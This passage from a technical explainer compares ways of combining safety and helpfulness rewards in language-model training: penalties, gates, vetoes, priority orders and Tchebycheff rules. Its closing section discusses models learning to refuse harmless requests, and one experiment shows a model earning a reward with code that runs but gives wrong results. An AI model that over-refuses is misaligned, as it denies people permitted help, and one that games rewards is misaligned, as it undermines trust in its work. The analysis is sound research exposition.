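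*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight. This can work because the penalty is zero once the average meets the limit, so the weight only has to be large enough. In the painkiller example without a KL penalty, any weight above 1.2 raises average safety to the floor, but with a lower weight the model writes only C despite the floor.

Fixing the weight also avoids the lag that is common with multipliers. λ keeps growing while safety is below the floor and is still high when safety passes it, so training continues to sacrifice helpfulness until λ comes down. The model can swing back and forth, and its quality then depends on when training stops. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* uses a modified update designed to make the final model settle.

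The swings get worse with many floors. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must be safe in every state. Each state needs its own multiplier, so a neural network has to estimate them, and the standard update makes training oscillate severely. Zhang and colleagues steadied training by adding a quadratic penalty for violations, and they report better safety and higher returns than earlier methods. Their work is on general reinforcement learning, but a developer who wants a separate floor for each kind of prompt would face a similar problem.

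Other successors aim for stronger guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit. Sampling error can hide a failure. If 1,000 replies have an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 2, the upper 95% confidence bound for the true average is about 0.004, just over a limit of zero. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model that runs during training to meet the limits, including slightly altered copies used only to collect feedback. This matters when real people use the model while it is learning. All of these guarantees apply to the cost score, so they depend on the accuracy of the cost model.

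### Paying for the easy objective only after the hard one

A *gate* applies one reward only if another reaches a threshold. For rewards r_k and r_l and threshold t, the gated reward is r_k if r_l ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues used one in their maths experiments to withhold the length reward from wrong answers.

Lowering the weight on length, which is equivalent to raising the weight on correctness, had barely loosened the length limit until the weight reached 0.25. A simplified case suggests why. Suppose a hard problem takes more tokens to solve than the limit allows, a full attempt succeeds with probability p, and a short guess is always wrong. With weight 1 on correctness and w on length, the attempt earns p on average and the guess earns w. Lowering w to 0.5 therefore helps only on problems that the model solves more than half the time. With the gate, the guess earns nothing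 and the attempt is better at any p. (GDPO standardises the rewards, so the exact thresholds differ.)

The table shows the effect of the gate on DeepSeek-R1-7B, trained with GDPO and equal weights.

| Test set | Accuracy, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Too long, no gate | Too long, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| AIME | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
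| Minerva | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Olympiad | 59.7% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

Accuracy on AIME was 55.4% before training. Training lowered it without the gate and raised it with the gate. The gate also led to more overlong answers, though still far fewer than the 85.6% before training. Liu and colleagues report that the gate loosened the length limit more than any of the lower weights did, and that changing the weight had a steadier effect with the gate in place.

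The gate was less useful with GRPO. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy fell by about one point on three of the other four sets. So the gate's benefit depends on the training algorithm as well as the ranking of answers.

In a later programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gated the length reward on passing every test, then added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four test sets, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Because the new reward was ungated, the model could earn it with code that ran but gave wrong results, and Liu and colleagues did not try gating it.

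The main drawback of gates is sparse rewards. If a reply must pass three independent tests before it earns a further reward, and it passes each half the time, only one reply in eight earns that reward. In about a third of groups of eight replies, none would earn it, and the model would learn nothing from the gated reward. Liu and colleagues' gate is milder because correctness keeps its own ungated reward. A developer can also start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

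### A veto on unsafe dialogues

Song and colleagues use safety as a gate on all the other rewards. Their dementia-care agent talks with a simulated patient, and a judge model checks each conversation for four kinds of serious violation, such as endorsing something unsafe. If the judge finds a violation, the conversation gets an advantage of −λ at every turn, however good the rest of it was. Otherwise, it keeps its ordinary advantage.

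The veto takes effect after the algorithm has compared the conversations in a group. If every conversation contains a violation, each one gets −λ, so the penalty doesn't cancel out as it would in an ordinary group comparison.

Song and colleagues first added only the veto to GDPO. Violations fell from 7.6% of test conversations to 2.8%, but a score for quality of care also fell, from 0.74 to 0.72, which they attribute to the agent becoming more cautious. They then added the veto to a version that also rewarded the agent at each turn for calming the patient and ranked conversations instead of standardising their scores. Violations fell from 6.8% to 2.1%, and quality of care stayed at 0.82. The veto therefore reduced quality of care little or not at all when the other rewards gave the agent enough guidance about good care.

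The rule is meant to give every violating conversation a lower advantage than every clean one in its group. This is guaranteed only if λ is above 5, because the ordinary advantage is the sum of five rank scores that each run from −1 to 1.

A hard veto still lets training trade violations for ordinary reward. Nothing can make up for a violation within one conversation, but training maximises an average over conversations. Suppose any conversation with a violation gets an advantage of −λ. A careful policy has an advantage of 0 in its other conversations and causes violations 2% of the time, while a less careful policy has an advantage of 1 in its other conversations and causes violations 5% of the time. The less careful policy has the higher average unless λ exceeds about 32.

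### Strict priority

A *priority order*, also called a lexicographic order, ranks replies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The painkiller replies rank D, A, C, B if safety comes first and correctness second, and C, B, A, D if correctness comes first and safety second.

The objection to strict priority is that it gives up any amount of a lower objective for a tiny gain in a higher one. With safety first, a useless reply that scores 0.81 on safety and 0 on everything else beats reply A, which scores 0.8 on all three objectives. When scores vary continuously, exact ties are so rare that the lower objectives hardly matter. A small error in the safety score can then decide the ranking.

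The usual fix is to count the first objective only up to a good enough level. If safety counts only up to 0.8, A and D tie on safety and A wins on correctness. B and C still rank below both, so this rule acts as a floor on each reply, and it also ranks replies that miss the floor by safety.

Pass-or-fail scores avoid the problem because they often tie. Liu and colleagues' gate is a priority order that uses such scores. A wrong answer totals 0, a correct but overlong answer totals 1, and a correct answer within the limit totals 2. Their results are therefore evidence that priority can work when the first objective has only two levels.

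For finer scales, a developer can rank the replies in each group and use their ranks as advantages. The developer then doesn't need to represent the whole order with one fixed reward, but small and large differences between replies have the same influence.

### Judging a reply by its weakest score

A *max-min* rule scores each reply by its lowest score and trains the model to raise it. A *Tchebycheff* rule, named after the mathematician, is a more adjustable version. The developer sets a target z_k for each objective, usually the best attainable score, and the reward is

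R = −max over k of wₖ(zₖ − rₖ).

This is the negative of the largest weighted shortfall from the targets. If all targets are 1 and the weights are equal, it ranks replies the same way the minimum does. Doubling the weight on safety makes A's largest weighted shortfall 0.4 and D's 0.3, so D ranks first.

Unlike a sum, a Tchebycheff rule can select any Pareto-optimal reply. A is selected if each weight is one divided by A's shortfall on that objective, which gives 5 for all three. Each of A's weighted shortfalls is then 1, so a reply with a lower maximum would have to beat A on every objective, which is impossible if A is Pareto-optimal.

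Because the maximum responds to only one score at a time, researchers often smooth it:

R = −μ ln Σₖ exp(wₖ(zₖ − rₖ)/μ).

A small μ gives almost the same result as the hard rule, and a large μ brings the ranking closer to that of a sum. The table compares the rules in this section, with equal weights and targets of 1 unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Floor of 0.8 on each reply's safety, then correctness plus clarity | A, D (B and C fail) |
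| Gate: correctness and clarity count only if safety is at least 0.6 | A and D tie, then C, B |
| Safety first, then correctness | D, A, C, B |
| Safety first but counted only up to 0.8, then correctness | A, D, C, B |
| Minimum | A, D, C, B |
| Tchebycheff with double weight on safety | D, A, C, B |
| Smoothed Tchebycheff, μ = 0.1 | A, D, C, B |
| Smoothed Tchebycheff, μ = 1 | C, A, D, B |

A developer can also apply the max-min rule to the model's average score on each objective. The lowest of these averages equals their smallest possible weighted average, so the problem again becomes a weighted sum, with weights that shift towards whichever objective has the lowest average. As with a floor on an average, individual replies can still score badly on an objective.

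Shapira, Xiong and Singh point out in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that changing the settings of a worst-case or other nonlinear rule normally means training again. Besides the projection method, which breaks such problems into a series of sums, they describe preparing a small set of models that together come close to the best result under a wide range of rules. People can then compare finished models before committing to a rule.

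Lu and Jiang compared nine methods on maths, including a Lagrangian method and a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. On the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, these two ended at about 44% accuracy, COVER at 42% and the fixed sum at about 36%. Their answers were three to four times as long as COVER's, so they probably kept more accuracy by giving up some brevity. Both methods still ended at least 10 points below their peak accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, neither showed interference, while accuracy under the fixed sum fell 20 points.

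A third method, MGDA, applies worst-case reasoning to each training step by combining the objectives' gradients so that the smallest improvement among them is as large as possible. On the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model it did worst of all, losing 42 points from its peak. One possible reason is that MGDA gives more weight to the objective with the smallest gradient, which may already be as high as it can go.

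### Noise in the weakest score

A minimum is sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a reply's true score is 0.8 on each of three dimensions, and each graded score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected average is 0.8, but the expected minimum is about 0.715, because the lowest score is usually one with a negative error. The minimum also varies more, with a standard deviation of about 0.075, compared with 0.058 for the average. With ten dimensions, the expected minimum would fall to about 0.65.

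Noise can change rankings because it lowers the expected minimum of a balanced reply more than that of a lopsided one, since any of the balanced reply's scores can turn out lowest. Under the same errors, a lopsided reply with true scores of 0.75, 1 and 1 has an expected minimum of about 0.746. This is higher than the balanced reply's expected minimum, even though the balanced reply's true minimum is 0.80. Noise can therefore reverse the preference for balance that the minimum was chosen to provide.

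Large grader errors do more damage when the reward is the minimum score than when it is the sum. If each of three graders independently gives a wrong zero 5% of the time, a perfect reply gets a reward of zero about 14% of the time. A grader much noisier than the rest produces most of the very low scores, so it has the most influence on which replies the model learns to avoid.

Smoothing helps because a smoothed minimum roughly averages scores that are close together and follows the lowest only when it is clearly lower. The developer should choose a μ that is large compared with the grading error but small compared with the differences that matter to her. She can also grade each reply several times and average the scores. Averaging four independent gradings halves the error and raises the expected minimum of the balanced reply to about 0.76. Lu and Jiang scored maths answers with fixed rules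 to avoid the errors of model graders, so their Tchebycheff results don't show how well the method handles noise.

### Needless refusals

A floor on safety can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Refusing is an easy way to score as safe, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses can be safe but useless. Limiting average harm across prompts adds another reason to refuse, because extra caution on harmless prompts offsets unsafe replies elsewhere. RePO removes that reason by giving no credit for making an already safe reply safer.

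However, when dangerous replies are rare, a limit on each reply can penalize mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and ten of its replies are dangerous. If the cost model flags all ten and 5% of the harmless replies, it flags about 60 in total, of which about 50 are harmless. Training pushes the model away from all 60, and the model may learn to refuse whole topics where false alarms are common.

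The best reply to this objection is to place floors only where the harm would be severe. If the ten dangerous replies all come from a set of 50 prompts about medication, and the floor applies only to that set, the number of false alarms drops from about 50 to two. On the other prompts, the developer can trade safety against helpfulness as usual. Song and colleagues' veto is similarly narrow, covering only serious violations and leaving the agent's manner to the other rewards.

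A narrow floor covers only the prompts the developer chose, so the ordinary exchange rate between objectives still applies to a dangerous request she did not anticipate. She should also test harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones and track how often the model refuses them.
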